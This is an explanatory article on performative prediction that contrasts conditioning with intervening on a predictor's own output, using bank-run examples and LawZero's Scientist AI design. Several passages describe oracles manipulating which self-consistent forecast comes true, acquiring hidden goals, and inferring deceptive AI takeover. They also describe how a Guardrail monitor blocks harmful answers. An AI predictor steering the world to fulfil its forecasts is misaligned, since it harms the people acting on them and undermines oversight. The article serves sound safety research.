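# Conditioning versus intervening on a predictor's own output

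## Why would anyone ask a predictor to ignore the effect of its own answer?

Conditioning and intervening are two ways of working out what would happen if a predictor's answer had no effect on the world. A predictor is a system that returns the probability of a statement given a context and does nothing else. *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Montreal nonprofit LawZero's introduction to its own design, gives an example in which the input is a sentence about rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and the output is 0.05. Researchers also call such question-answering systems oracles.

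Many forecasts affect what they describe because people read them and act, though a forecast of rain doesn't affect the rain. When a forecast does influence the outcome, it makes sense to ask what would happen without that influence. This question has two meanings, which can give different numbers.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A system that forecasts bank runs can affect whether they happen. In a run, so many depositors withdraw their money at once that the bank cannot pay them all, because it has lent out most of what they deposited. A depositor who expects others to withdraw therefore has good reason to withdraw first, even if the bank was sound beforehand. If depositors read a forecast that a run is likely, they may start one, while a forecast that a run is unlikely can help keep them calm. An alarming forecast can also prevent a run if the central bank reads it and lends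 the bank enough cash in time.

Social scientists argued about such cases long before anyone trained a neural network. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) begin their history with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would cause activity that invalidated it. Robert Merton used a bank run to illustrate the idea in his 1948 essay "The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy". In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which don't affect events, from public ones, which do, and asked when a public prediction can still come true.

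Machine-learning researchers call a prediction performative if releasing it changes the probability of what it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give one example in which the probability rises and one in which it falls. A video platform predicts that a visitor will like a video, so it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, so drivers switch to it and the road fills up. Sometimes the purpose of a prediction is to prevent what it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) mentions medical predictions, which doctors want early so that they can prevent the illness.

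Performativity gives a predictor two ways to reduce its error. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a newly deployed model's error into its error on the data from before deployment and the change in error caused by the world's reaction to the deployment. Learning the patterns in the existing data better reduces the first part. The total also falls if the model's predictions push people towards behaviour that it predicts well, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering.

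A predictor that is good at forecasting bank runs has to represent what causes them, and published forecasts are among the causes. So a complete model of the world contains a variable for the predictor's own released answer, called the output variable. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, explains that an estimator that ignores the effects of its own estimates risks systematic error, while one that accounts for them may have an incentive to pick estimates that will come true because it gave them.

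If a formal model includes the predictor's output, it must also handle queries about that output. Any statement can be the subject of a query, and the answer released to each query is itself a fact about the world that someone could ask about. Someone could ask how likely a run is, then how likely the system is to publish a high figure for the run, and so on without end. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which gives the mathematical account of LawZero's design, addresses this by building the language in levels. The bottom level holds ordinary statements. For every query that can be formed from those statements, the next level adds statements giving the binary digits of the released answer. The construction then repeats on the enlarged set. The resulting language is infinite but countable, and it includes statements about every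 answer the system might release.

### Several answers that would each come true

Suppose depositors trust the bank forecast a great deal. If the system publishes a high probability, many of them withdraw, and a run becomes about as likely as the forecast indicated. If it publishes a low probability, hardly anyone withdraws and a run stays unlikely. Both forecasts are self-consistent, meaning that each is still correct after people react to it, but the low one is much better for the town.

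*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives a similar example with numbers. A founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will see the answer. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.9 and, less stably, 0.8 are all self-consistent, meaning that announcing one makes it the true probability. Accuracy is little help in choosing between them. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, penalises a forecast by its squared distance from the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). A self-consistent forecast p therefore has an expected penalty of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for both 0.1 and 0.9, and 0.16 for 0.8. A system that minimises the penalty on its announced forecasts would have no reason to prefer 0.9 to 0.1, and would avoid 0.8 only because it leaves the founder's future less certain.

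The safety worry is that whatever picks one of several self-consistent answers also picks what happens next. Heitzig says a capable system could learn to manipulate the rule for picking, and thinks hidden goals could plausibly emerge this way, such as a preference for worlds that are easier to predict. Rubi and Johannes, in a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, make the same point with a trusted oracle for the stock market, where either "prices will rise" or "prices will fall" would come true once traders had read it. They add that the most predictable worlds might be very bad ones, perhaps with no living people in them. Asking the oracle to choose whichever answer is better for humanity would require somebody to specify what is better for humanity, which is the problem that people had hoped to avoid by building an oracle instead of an agent.

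Confining the system does not remove the difficulty. Even if the confinement is perfect, as *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) assumes for the sake of argument, the oracle can still affect the world through its answers. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and has to predict how Brazil will do at the World Cup. He can be sure of being right if he predicts a defeat and throws the match.

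A predictor's influence becomes dangerous when the predictor has discretion over which future to bring about and there is some pressure on how it uses that discretion. Influence alone is not the problem, since people consult forecasts in order to act on them, as Heitzig insists. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) adds that the best warning of a future risk is one that leads people to prevent it. A forecast that a bank will fail has done its job if it prompts a rescue. Accuracy alone does not ensure a good choice of future either. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that one can always find accurate predictions of social events efficiently, but also shows that such predictions are often undesirable. The examples of the founder, the traders and the footballer are thought experiments about incentives. How far they apply to a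 real predictor depends on how its developers train it, especially on whether they ever score it on forecasts that people have already read and acted on.

The no-effect query is meant to keep the predictor from choosing among valid answers. The user asks how likely a run would be if the predictor's answer influenced nothing, so the calculation excludes depositors' reaction to the forecast. Rubi and Johannes observe that only one prediction is valid when the rest of the world is held constant. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) suggested such queries in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* as one of several safeguards for the Scientist AI.

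### The Scientist AI design

The Scientist AI is LawZero's proposal for a highly capable system with no goals of its own. The design is still in progress, and the 2026 safety paper states what several of its parts must achieve without giving finished algorithms for them.

The Predictor's developers train it to approximate a Bayesian posterior, which one gets by starting with prior probabilities for many possible causal models of the world and reweighting each model by how well it accounts for a fixed body of data. Most text enters that data as a record of who said what. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company's statement that its product is safe counts as evidence that the company made the statement, and the Predictor still has to estimate whether the product is safe. A posterior is an attractive target because the prior and the data determine exactly one correct probability for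 any query whose context has a probability above zero, without any preference about outcomes. The developers also follow a rule they call consequence-invariance, which forbids rewarding the Predictor for anything its released answers bring about.

The Scaffold is ordinary code that calls the Predictor and decides what to release. Before releasing an answer, it uses the Predictor again, this time as the Guardrail. The Guardrail estimates the probability of a harm the designers have specified, once assuming the Scaffold releases the answer and once assuming it releases nothing. If releasing the answer raises the log-odds of the harm (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)) by at least a set threshold, the Scaffold returns the symbol "noprediction" instead of a number. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would yield five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance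 that it would. The estimated chance that telling the user this would lead to a harmful event is 30 per cent, and the user gets "noprediction".

This arrangement requires distinguishing two things that people would ordinarily both call "the prediction". Bengio and colleagues write Q for the trained Predictor, a function that takes in queries and returns probabilities, and Q̃ for what the Scaffold releases. Q always gives a number, but the Scaffold may release "noprediction" instead, or a different number chosen to remain correct after publication. Only Q̃ can start a bank run, because depositors can't react to a number that stays inside the machine. Q̃ is the output variable, an event in the world with causes and effects, and Q computes the probabilities of those effects. A no-effect query is a query to Q about a world in which Q̃ has no effects.

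### A causal picture with three variables

To make "does nothing" precise, we need a way to write down what causes what. The standard tool is the structural causal model, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl did the most to develop. It has one equation for each variable, which gives the variable's value from its direct causes and chance. Three variables are enough for the bank example: the bank's financial condition (C), the released answer (Q̃), and whether a run takes place (Y).

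- C = f₁(chance)
- Q̃ = f₂(C, chance)
- Y = f₃(C, Q̃, chance)

A causal graph shows the same information as arrows, one from each direct cause to its effect. This graph has three arrows. C → Y is there because weak banks suffer more runs, whatever anyone forecasts. C → Q̃ is there because the Predictor's information includes news about the bank, so the forecast tends to be alarming when the bank is weak. Q̃ → Y, the performative arrow, is there because depositors read the forecast and act on it. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) uses the same graph for performative prediction in general, with a person's features in place of the bank's condition.

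Alarming forecasts and bank runs would occur together even if no depositor ever read a forecast, because a weak bank produces both. Somebody with a long record of both would see the association but could not tell from it alone how much came from depositors reacting to forecasts and how much came from the state of the bank.

In this model, an answer most obviously has no effect when the Scaffold withholds it, so we can read "suppose the answer has no effect" as supposing that Q̃ is "noprediction". One way to apply this supposition is to condition on it, which means looking only at the weeks in which it is true. But the Guardrail does not withhold forecasts at random. If it withholds them mostly when the bank is weak, because publication is then most likely to make depositors panic, the weeks without a forecast are disproportionately weeks with a weak bank. Runs are therefore more common in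 those weeks, although the missing forecast caused none of them.

One can also read the instruction as an intervention on the model, which means setting Q̃ to "noprediction" whatever the Guardrail would have done and leaving the probabilities for the bank's condition unchanged. We learn nothing about the bank from a silence imposed from outside, so the probability of a run is lower than in the weeks the Guardrail selected. Both calculations use the same model and the same bank, and both fit the same English sentence, so the wording doesn't settle which probability the person asking wanted.

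## What do conditioning and intervening compute, and when do their answers differ?

Both calculations start from a joint probability distribution, which gives a probability to every combination of the variables' values. In the bank example, one entry is the probability that the bank is weak, nobody reads this week's forecast and a run follows. Conditioning uses only this distribution. Intervening also uses the causal graph, which shows what normally causes each event and therefore what an intervention would override.

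### The two formulas

Let e be the event we suppose and y the outcome we ask about. To condition on e, we divide the probability that both happen by the probability that e happens:

P(y | e) = P(y, e) / P(e)

Conditioning on an event e discards every case without e and scales up the rest until their probabilities add up to 1. The remaining cases keep the same proportions, so anything that tends to accompany e becomes more probable, including the causes of e.

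To intervene, we first break the joint distribution into one factor for each variable, namely the probability of its value given its direct causes. With c for the bank's financial condition, the factors are:

P(c, e, y) = P(c) × P(e | c) × P(y | c, e)

The middle factor describes how e normally comes about. An intervention replaces that process, so we delete the factor and leave the others alone. The result is called the truncated factorisation:

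P(c, y | do(e)) = P(c) × P(y | c, e)

Adding this up over the possible conditions of the bank gives P(y | do(e)).

In *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, Pearl (1995) justifies the deletion with structural equations. Each equation represents a separate mechanism, so overriding one doesn't disturb the others. Setting a variable from outside means removing its equation and substituting the chosen value for the variable in the other equations. Pearl credits Strotz and Wold (1960) with first describing interventions as "wiping out" equations. The formula is correct only if the graph includes every common cause of two or more of its variables, even those that can't be measured.

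We can also write conditioning as a sum over the bank's possible conditions, which makes the two operations easy to compare:

P(y | e) = Σ P(c | e) × P(y | c, e)

P(y | do(e)) = Σ P(c) × P(y | c, e)

Both lines use the same probability of a run for each kind of bank and differ only in how they weight the kinds. Conditioning weights each kind by how common it is among the cases where e happens, while intervening weights it by how common it is overall.

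### A forecast that nobody reads

Suppose the bank is weak with probability 0.2. A regulator withholds the forecast with probability 0.10 if the bank is weak and 0.01 if it is sound. When this happens, nobody reads the forecast and Q̃ is "noprediction". In a week with an unread forecast, a run has probability 0.5 if the bank is weak and 0.05 if it is sound.

Conditioning on the forecast's being unread takes three steps:

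- P(unread) = 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.028
- P(weak | unread) = 0.02 / 0.028 ≈ 0.714
- P(run | unread) ≈ 0.714 × 0.5 + 0.286 × 0.05 ≈ 0.371

Intervening leaves the probability of weakness at 0.2 and takes one step:

- P(run | do(unread)) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14

The same figures are easier to follow as counts over 10,000 weeks.

| Bank | Weeks | Weeks with an unread forecast | Runs in those weeks | Runs if every forecast went unread |
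|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2,000 | 200 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Sound | 8,000 | 80 | 4 | 400 |
| Total | 10,000 | 280 | 104 | 1,400 |

Conditioning gives 104 runs in 280 weeks, or 0.371, while intervening gives 1,400 runs in 10,000 weeks, or 0.14. Neither calculation uses the probability of a run after depositors have read a forecast, so both leave out the depositors' reaction, as a no-effect query requires. The answers differ because weak banks account for a fifth of all weeks but more than two thirds of the weeks in which the regulator stepped in.

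A depositor who notices that this week's forecast is missing, and knows nothing else about the bank, should put the chance of a run at 0.371, because the missing forecast is evidence that the regulator saw signs of trouble. If a technical fault kept every forecast from reaching its readers, the chance of a run would be 0.14.

Anyone who knows the regulator's rule and which kind of bank each week had can compute the interventional answer from the 280 unread weeks alone, without withholding all 10,000 forecasts. Pearl also writes the truncated formula as the joint probability divided by P(e | c), which gives more weight to the unread weeks in which withholding was unlikely. The regulator withholds one in ten forecasts for a weak bank and one in 100 for a sound bank, so each unread week with a weak bank counts as 10 weeks and each with a sound bank counts as 100. The 100 runs on weak banks in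 unread weeks then count as 1,000 and the 4 on sound banks count as 400, which again makes 1,400.

### When the answers agree

With only two kinds of bank, the gap between the answers is a product of two differences:

P(run | unread) − P(run | do(unread)) = [P(weak | unread) − P(weak)] × [P(run | weak, unread) − P(run | sound, unread)]

With the bank's numbers this is 0.514 × 0.45, or about 0.231. The gap disappears if either difference is zero, which happens when an unread forecast carries no information about the bank, or when weak and sound banks are equally likely to suffer a run if the forecast goes unread. The gap can also change sign if the regulator withholds forecasts mainly for sound banks. With the probabilities 0.10 and 0.01 swapped, conditioning would give about 0.061, below the interventional 0.14. So conditioning can give a higher or lower probability of a run than intervening,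 depending on who withholds forecasts and why.

Withholding forecasts at random makes the first difference zero. Suppose a random number generator decides which forecasts to withhold, at the same overall rate of 0.028. The 280 unread weeks then include about 56 with a weak bank and 224 with a sound one, the same proportions as in the whole record. About 28 runs occur in the weak-bank weeks and 11.2 in the sound-bank weeks, and 39.2 out of 280 is 0.14. The result is the same at any rate above zero, as long as the rate is equal for both kinds of bank. Erasure, a training method that withholds answers at random in order to score them, depends on this difference being zero.

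The answers also agree without randomising when the question's context specifies every common cause of the event and the outcome, and none of the event's effects. If we know that the bank is weak, we learn nothing more about its condition from an unread forecast, and both operations give 0.5. If we know that it is sound, both give 0.05. The 0.371 and the 0.14 are weighted averages of these two figures.

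According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, conditioning and intervening give the same probability if the context blocks every back-door path from the event to the outcome and includes nothing that the event causes. Pearl calls this graphical test the back-door criterion. A back-door path is a chain of arrows, whichever way they point, that connects the event to the outcome and starts with an arrow into the event. Here the path runs from the unread forecast back to the bank's condition and then to the run.

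The criterion can be easier to satisfy than it sounds. Suppose the regulator's only information about the bank is an inspection report, and the regulator decides by reading it. A context that includes the report blocks the path even if nobody outside the bank knows its true condition, because we then learn nothing more about the bank from the decision to withhold. In practice it may be simpler to list everything the regulator looked at than everything that causes bank runs.

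An intervention on an event can change the event's effects, so those effects need separate treatment. Suppose the context mentions a queue outside the bank this morning. If we saw the queue after the forecast had already gone unread, the forecast can't have caused it, and the queue is evidence that the bank is in trouble. If we saw it in an ordinary week and are asking what would have happened had nobody read the forecast, the queue might not have formed, because the forecast may have caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates these questions by the order of the steps. For an intervention, we change the model first and then update on what we observe. For a counterfactual, we first use what we observed to update our beliefs about the background causes, then change the model. The order makes no difference for the bank's condition, which a forecast released later can't alter.

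Adding context can also make conditioning and intervening give different answers. Suppose the regulator withholds forecasts only when it is short of staff, which has nothing to do with the bank. It misses an inspection deadline either when it is short of staff or when the bank's books are in a mess, and messy books make a run more likely. Without further context, conditioning and intervening agree. If we then learn that the regulator missed the deadline, a withheld forecast means the regulator was short of staff, which would explain the missed deadline without messy books, so conditioning lowers the probability of a run. Intervening doesn't lower it, because withholding the forecast ourselves gives us no evidence about the regulator's staffing. This is why the back-door criterion covers all the connecting paths, including those that run through a common effect as well as those that run through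 a common cause.

### What each operation needs, and where it fails

Conditioning requires no assumptions about causes. Someone with a long enough weekly record of forecasts and runs can estimate P(y | e) without knowing why the regulator acts. The estimate correctly describes the weeks in which forecasts went unread.

The ratio is undefined, however, when P(e) is zero. If the system has released every forecast and is certain to go on doing so, the ratio is zero divided by zero. The Predictor's posterior target has the same limitation. A small P(e) also makes the ratio hard to estimate in practice. At a rate of 0.028, five years of weekly forecasts contain about seven unread ones, which is very little data for estimating the frequency of runs.

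Intervening seems to avoid this problem. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines explicitly allow an intervention to force a variable to a value that never occurs in the population. Deleting the factor P(e | c) removes the division by P(e), so we can set Q̃ to "noprediction" even if the Scaffold would never choose it.

But the truncated formula still contains P(y | c, e), the probability of a run given the bank's condition and an unread forecast. Suppose the regulator never withholds a forecast when the bank is sound. Every unread forecast then belongs to a weak bank, so conditioning on an unread forecast gives a run probability of 0.5. Intervening also requires the probability of a run at a sound bank with an unread forecast, and the record contains no such week. Pearl's definition of when data determine a causal effect accordingly covers only distributions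 that give every combination of values a positive probability. The 0.05 must instead come from the structural causal model's equation for runs, which rests on general knowledge about depositors, so the answer depends on the model being right.

Researchers who can run a simulator can create the missing cases, which nobody can do with real depositors. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) do this in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, which studies trained agents in small grid worlds. When an intervention forces a transition that the system would never make by itself, they start new simulations from that point and use them to estimate the later probabilities.

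The main weakness of intervening is that it depends on a correct causal model. Suppose a missing forecast weakens the bank, because other banks stop lending to it when they see no forecast. The arrow then points from the forecast to the bank's condition. The joint distribution factorises as P(e) × P(c | e) × P(y | c, e), and deleting the factor for e leaves the weights P(c | e), so intervening gives 0.371. Both graphs fit the 10,000 weeks equally well, so choosing between 0.14 and 0.371 requires knowledge from outside the table, such as that the bank got into trouble before the forecast went missing. A modeller who left the bank's condition out of the graph would also compute 0.371, and would wrongly report it as the effect of an intervention.

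Déletang and colleagues found the same problem in an experiment. They trained two agents to fetch a reward pill from one end of a T-shaped maze with a floor of either grass or sand. Agent A trained only in mazes where the floor type matched the pill's side, while agent B trained with every combination of floor and side. In mazes with the matching floor, both agents went left with probability 0.996 when the pill was on the left. The researchers then placed the pill independently of the floor. Agent B still went to the left-hand pill with probability 0.996, but agent A did so with probability 0.536, little better than chance, because it had learned to follow the floor. Someone who saw the agents only in matching mazes would have had no reason to think they differed.

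Randomised experiments like this one can test causal assumptions. Pearl acknowledges that without such experiments, people usually can't test the assumptions in a causal graph. Drawing the graph at least makes the assumptions explicit, so that others can dispute them.

An intervention can also be ambiguous. Spirtes and Scheines give the example of total cholesterol, which is the sum of one kind that causes heart disease and another that prevents it. In their invented figures, a diet that brings total cholesterol to a medium level leaves the probability of heart disease at 0.1 or 0.8, depending on which kind the diet reduces. Setting total cholesterol to medium therefore has no single effect, and a clinical trial of one diet would not reveal this. Keeping a forecast from its readers is ambiguous in a similar way. A server can fail quietly, or the regulator can go on television to announce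 a ban, which might start a run. The calculation that gave 0.14 assumes that depositors react the same way to the missing forecast whatever the cause. To make do(unread) precise, one must say how the forecast comes to be unread, or show that the cause makes no difference.

### Intervening as conditioning on a different event

Intervening uses a causal model and conditioning does not, but we can rewrite any intervention as ordinary conditioning if we add variables. Balke and Pearl (2013), in *Counterfactual Probabilities*, describe the variables required. They sort all the unknown factors that influence a variable by the rule those factors produce for getting from the variable's listed causes to its value. The new variable, called a response variable, records which rule is in force.

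The regulator can follow one of four rules: never withhold the forecast, withhold it only if the bank is weak, withhold it only if the bank is sound, or always withhold it. Suppose the last rule applies in 1 per cent of weeks, when a server fault keeps the forecast from everybody. In another 9 per cent, the regulator is on alert and withholds the forecast only if the bank is weak. In the remaining 90 per cent, it never withholds the forecast. Suppose also that the rule in force is independent of the bank's condition and of whatever else influences runs. The forecast then goes unread with probability 0.10 for a weak bank and 0.01 for a sound one, as before.

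The 280 unread weeks fall into two groups. Server faults account for 100 of them, 20 with weak banks and 10 runs, and 80 with sound banks and 4 runs. The alert regulator accounts for the other 180, all with weak banks, and these contain 90 runs. Conditioning on "the forecast went unread" pools the groups and gives 104 runs in 280 weeks. Conditioning on "the rule was to withhold regardless of the bank's condition" keeps only the server faults and gives 14 runs in 100 weeks, which is the interventional answer of 0.14. This second calculation applies the ratio formula to a narrower event and doesn't use a do-operator.

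Conditioning on a server fault matches intervening to cause one here only because the fault is assumed to be independent of whether the bank is weak. If worried customers crashed the server whenever the bank was weak, conditioning on a fault would raise the probability of weakness, and the result would no longer match the intervention.

The problem of zero probability can also return. The figures 0.10 and 0.01 also fit a regulator who withholds only for weak banks in 10 per cent of weeks, only for sound banks in 1 per cent, and never in the other 89 per cent. In that model no week has the rule "always withhold", so conditioning on it is undefined. We can avoid this by adding the intervention to the model as a variable, an approach that Pearl used in 1993 and describes as equivalent to removing equations. The variable is a switch with no causes of its own, which either leaves the regulator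 alone or forces the forecast to stay unread. Any positive probability of the switch being on will do, because conditioning on "the switch is on" gives 0.14 in every case.

The difference also matters to philosophers, because evidential decision theorists evaluate an act by how probable good outcomes are given that the agent performs it, while causal decision theorists evaluate it by what it would bring about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Cheryl, who sometimes has a potassium deficiency that makes her both eat bananas and suffer migraines. A migraine has probability 0.65 on days when she eats a banana and 0.12 on days when she doesn't. If she intervenes on whether she eats one, the probability is 0.26 either way, because bananas don't cause her migraines. Under the simplest form of evidential theory, she should avoid bananas, while under causal theory she should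 enjoy them.

Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), argued that much of this debate was misplaced. On their account, the two camps condition on different events, one on the event E and the other on an action I that brings E about. The blog post *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions* presents this as a proposal that everyone should use conditional probabilities, with the remaining dispute being over whether a given act counts as an intervention. Its example is an experiment in which subjects take a treatment because the experimenters pay them, so whether they take it doesn't depend on how much they care about their health. Hitchcock (2015), in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, later extended the analysis to decisions involving crystal balls and time travellers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if Cheryl knows she is intervening,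 she should no longer believe that her potassium level determines her breakfast, and conditioning on the banana then also gives 0.26.

If Glymour and Meek are right, it is misleading to call conditioning and intervening rival methods. In the bank example, the probability of a run is 0.371 given that the forecast went unread, and 0.14 given that something unconnected with the bank kept it from being read. Both figures are correct, and they don't contradict each other.

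The rewriting doesn't make causal knowledge unnecessary, though. Someone who has only the joint distribution of the bank's condition, unread forecasts and runs can't tell which weeks had a server fault or work out the distribution of the response variable. Some counterfactual questions require even more causal detail than interventional ones. In an example from Balke and Pearl, Bob attends 90 per cent of the parties that Ann attends and misses 90 per cent of those she misses. Tonight both are absent, and we want to know how likely Bob would have been to come if Ann had. If his occasional absences come from illness, the answer is 90 per cent. If they come only from anger at Ann, which makes him do the opposite of whatever she does, the answer is 100 per cent, because their joint absence shows that he isn't angry tonight. If we instead intervene to make Ann attend a future party, the probability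 that Bob attends is 90 per cent under either explanation.

Researchers also dispute whether response variables describe anything real. Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, agrees with the statistician Philip Dawid that adding meaningful hidden variables cannot always make a probabilistic model deterministic. If the regulator's decision about a weak bank is partly pure chance, there may be no fact about what the regulator would have decided that same week had the bank been sound. This objection is a bigger problem for the usual account of counterfactual probabilities than for interventions. Beckers defines interventions by the truncated factorisation, without response variables, and under that definition the bank's figure is still 0.14.

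Rewriting an intervention as conditioning is useful for LawZero's design, whose target is a posterior and so requires conditioning. Bengio and colleagues point out that an expression such as do(Q̃ = q), which sets the released answer to the number q, isn't a statement in their formal language, so their model doesn't cover queries containing it. They propose treating an intervention as conditioning on a response variable, citing Balke and Pearl, but leave the work for later. They would have to make causal mechanisms basic objects of the language, whereas each causal model now fixes its own mechanisms. They would also have to build the definition of a causal model into the same level-by-level construction that generates the statements about released answers. Until someone does this, their formal posterior gives probabilities only for conditional queries.

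## Which causal arrows must be cut for an answer to have no effect?

Even if LawZero's formal language included do(Q̃ = q), that expression would not describe an answer without effects. Setting the released answer to q deletes the equation that normally produces it, which removes the arrows into Q̃. The arrows out of Q̃ stay, so depositors still read the answer and react to it.

LawZero wants its Predictor to treat a released answer as an intervention, written do(Q̃ = q). Bengio and colleagues require that adding this term to a query's context may change the probabilities of future events but not of past ones. In the bank example, an alarm imposed from outside doesn't change the probability that the bank is weak, but it can still frighten depositors.

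### An alarm that everyone reads

Suppose depositors now read every forecast. The system issues an alarm with probability 0.9 if the bank is weak and 0.1 if it is sound. After an alarm, a run has probability 0.8 at a weak bank and 0.2 at a sound one. The bank is weak with probability 0.2, as before.

Conditioning on the alarm takes two steps:

- P(alarm) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26
- P(run | alarm) = (0.18 × 0.8 + 0.08 × 0.2) / 0.26 ≈ 0.615

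Setting the alarm takes one:

- P(run | do(alarm)) = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

If depositors have no forecast to react to, the probability of a run is still 0.14. Using P(run | do(alarm)), which is 0.32, to exclude their reaction would therefore give more than twice the correct figure. The difference between 0.32 and 0.14 is the effect of reading the alarm, which raises the probability of a run from 0.5 to 0.8 at a weak bank and from 0.05 to 0.2 at a sound one. The difference between 0.615 and 0.32 arises because the alarm is evidence that the bank is weak, as it is in 69 per cent of the weeks with an alarm.

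To get 0.14 from the causal model, we need a variable M for what depositors read. Normally M is a copy of Q̃, so the performative arrow becomes a chain, Q̃ → M → Y. Setting M to "nothing" is an ordinary do-operation on the message instead of the answer, and it deletes the equation that copies Q̃ to M.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws a similar arrangement as a twin network, a graph with two copies of the world. People read the answer in the actual copy. The system's reward depends only on the other copy, where nobody reads it, so the system can't increase its reward by influencing the actual copy.

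Cutting the arrows into the answer and cutting the link out of it are separate choices, so there are four possible figures for a week with an alarm:

| | Depositors read the alarm | Nobody reads the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm depends on the bank as usual | 0.615 | 0.362 |
| Somebody sets the alarm from outside | 0.32 | 0.14 |

Given that the system produced an alarm this week, the probability that a run would have occurred had nobody read it is 0.362. The calculation, (0.18 × 0.5 + 0.08 × 0.05) / 0.26, keeps the alarm's evidence about the bank but leaves out the panic. The result is close to the earlier 0.371 only by coincidence. When the Predictor works out its answer to a no-effect query, there is no alarm yet to learn from, so the figure is 0.14. The arrow from the bank's condition to the answer can then stay in the model without changing the result.

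Some models have no arrows into the answer. Heitzig notes that if someone hands hypothetical answers to an oracle from outside, conditioning and intervening give the same result. In the bank example, both would give 0.32, which would include the depositors' reaction.

### Deleted, ignored, blank or never built

Researchers have proposed several suppositions under which an answer would have no effect, and they don't all remove the same influences.

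| Supposition | What it cuts | What can still influence a run |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is deleted | The link from the answer to its readers | Knowledge that somebody asked; other forecasts |
| Readers ignore the answer | The link from reading to acting | Other forecasts; under conditioning, whatever made people ignore it |
| The answer is blank | The arrows into the answer | Readers' reaction to a blank |
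| A blank triggers a predefined action | The arrows into the answer | The action |
| A simpler predictor gives a fixed answer | The arrows into the answer | Readers' reaction to that answer |
| The system was never built | The answer and all knowledge of the system | Demand for a replacement; other forecasts |
| Nobody can build such a system | The answers of all such systems | Human forecasters and simpler programs |

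The original proposal is to delete the answer. In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, an automated system occasionally hides the oracle's output from people and scores it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* has a variant that deletes the output only in the model the system plans with. Even with the answer deleted, depositors in the supposed world may still know that the forecaster exists and that the regulator has asked it about their bank, and the question alone might worry them.

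If people read the answer and ignore it, the choice between conditioning and intervening matters a great deal. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) point out that people are unlikely to ignore a powerful predictor, so conditioning on their ignoring it suggests that something strange is going on. They worry that the predictor would infer that a deceptive AI has already taken over.

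Some invented figures show how strong this inference could be. Suppose the model gives a takeover a probability of 1 in 1,000, and people would have a 1 in 2 chance of ignoring the predictor after a takeover and a 1 in 10,000 chance otherwise. Conditioning on people ignoring the predictor raises the probability of a takeover to about 83 per cent, while intervening to make them ignore its answer leaves that probability at 1 in 1,000.

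To make conditioning less misleading, Hubinger and colleagues suggest that people commit in advance to ignoring the output whenever a true random number generator produces a certain number. The user could then condition on that number. But the model might still suspect that a deceptive AI had tampered with the generator. People in the predicted world might also take the unlikely number as evidence that they live in a simulation, and change their behaviour.

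A blank answer still has effects because it is itself an answer. Heitzig treats it as a refusal and uses the reaction to it as his baseline. In his example, the founder's startup succeeds with probability 0.4 after a refusal, which is different from all three self-consistent forecasts. Likewise, setting Q̃ to "noprediction" gives 0.14 only if depositors react to a refusal as they would to having nothing to read.

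In LawZero's design, "noprediction" can also trigger a safe fallback policy. Suppose the policy is an emergency loan that halves the probability of a run at either kind of bank. Setting the answer to "noprediction" then gives a run probability of 0.07. This is a correct forecast of what happens when the system withholds its answer, but it would be a misleading estimate of the risk the bank faces by itself.

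Rubi and Johannes suggest imagining that the system is replaced by a simpler oracle that gives a fixed set of probabilities. There is then only one valid prediction, because the imagined answer no longer depends on the real one. That prediction still depends on which replacement is imagined. If the replacement issued an alarm every week, the predicted probability of a bank run would be 0.32, the figure for do(alarm). They warn that this approach would be risky if the predictor could influence the choice of replacement.

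If we suppose that the system was never built, people don't even know about it. But they still have their reasons for wanting one, so they might build another and ask it the same question. Supposing that nobody can build an oracle prevents this, but describes a world very different from ours. Rubi and Johannes think it might still produce useful research on AI alignment, but not good policies for delaying the deployment of artificial general intelligence. It is also hard to say which systems the supposition should exclude, since trading programs can cause crashes and people can inflate asset bubbles without technical help.

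Another option is to ask only about times before the system existed, because its output cannot change them. Hubinger and colleagues think this is promising, particularly if the user can describe a past that differs from the real one. However, the model's predictions may be conditioned on its own existence as a fixed fact, and so lead back to a world that contains it.

### Influence through other predictors

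If depositors panic at an alarm from either of two forecasting services, cutting the link from one service's answer may not change the probability of a run. Suppose the second service has issued an alarm with the same accuracy and effect as before. The probability of a run is then 0.615 whether or not anyone reads the first service's answer.

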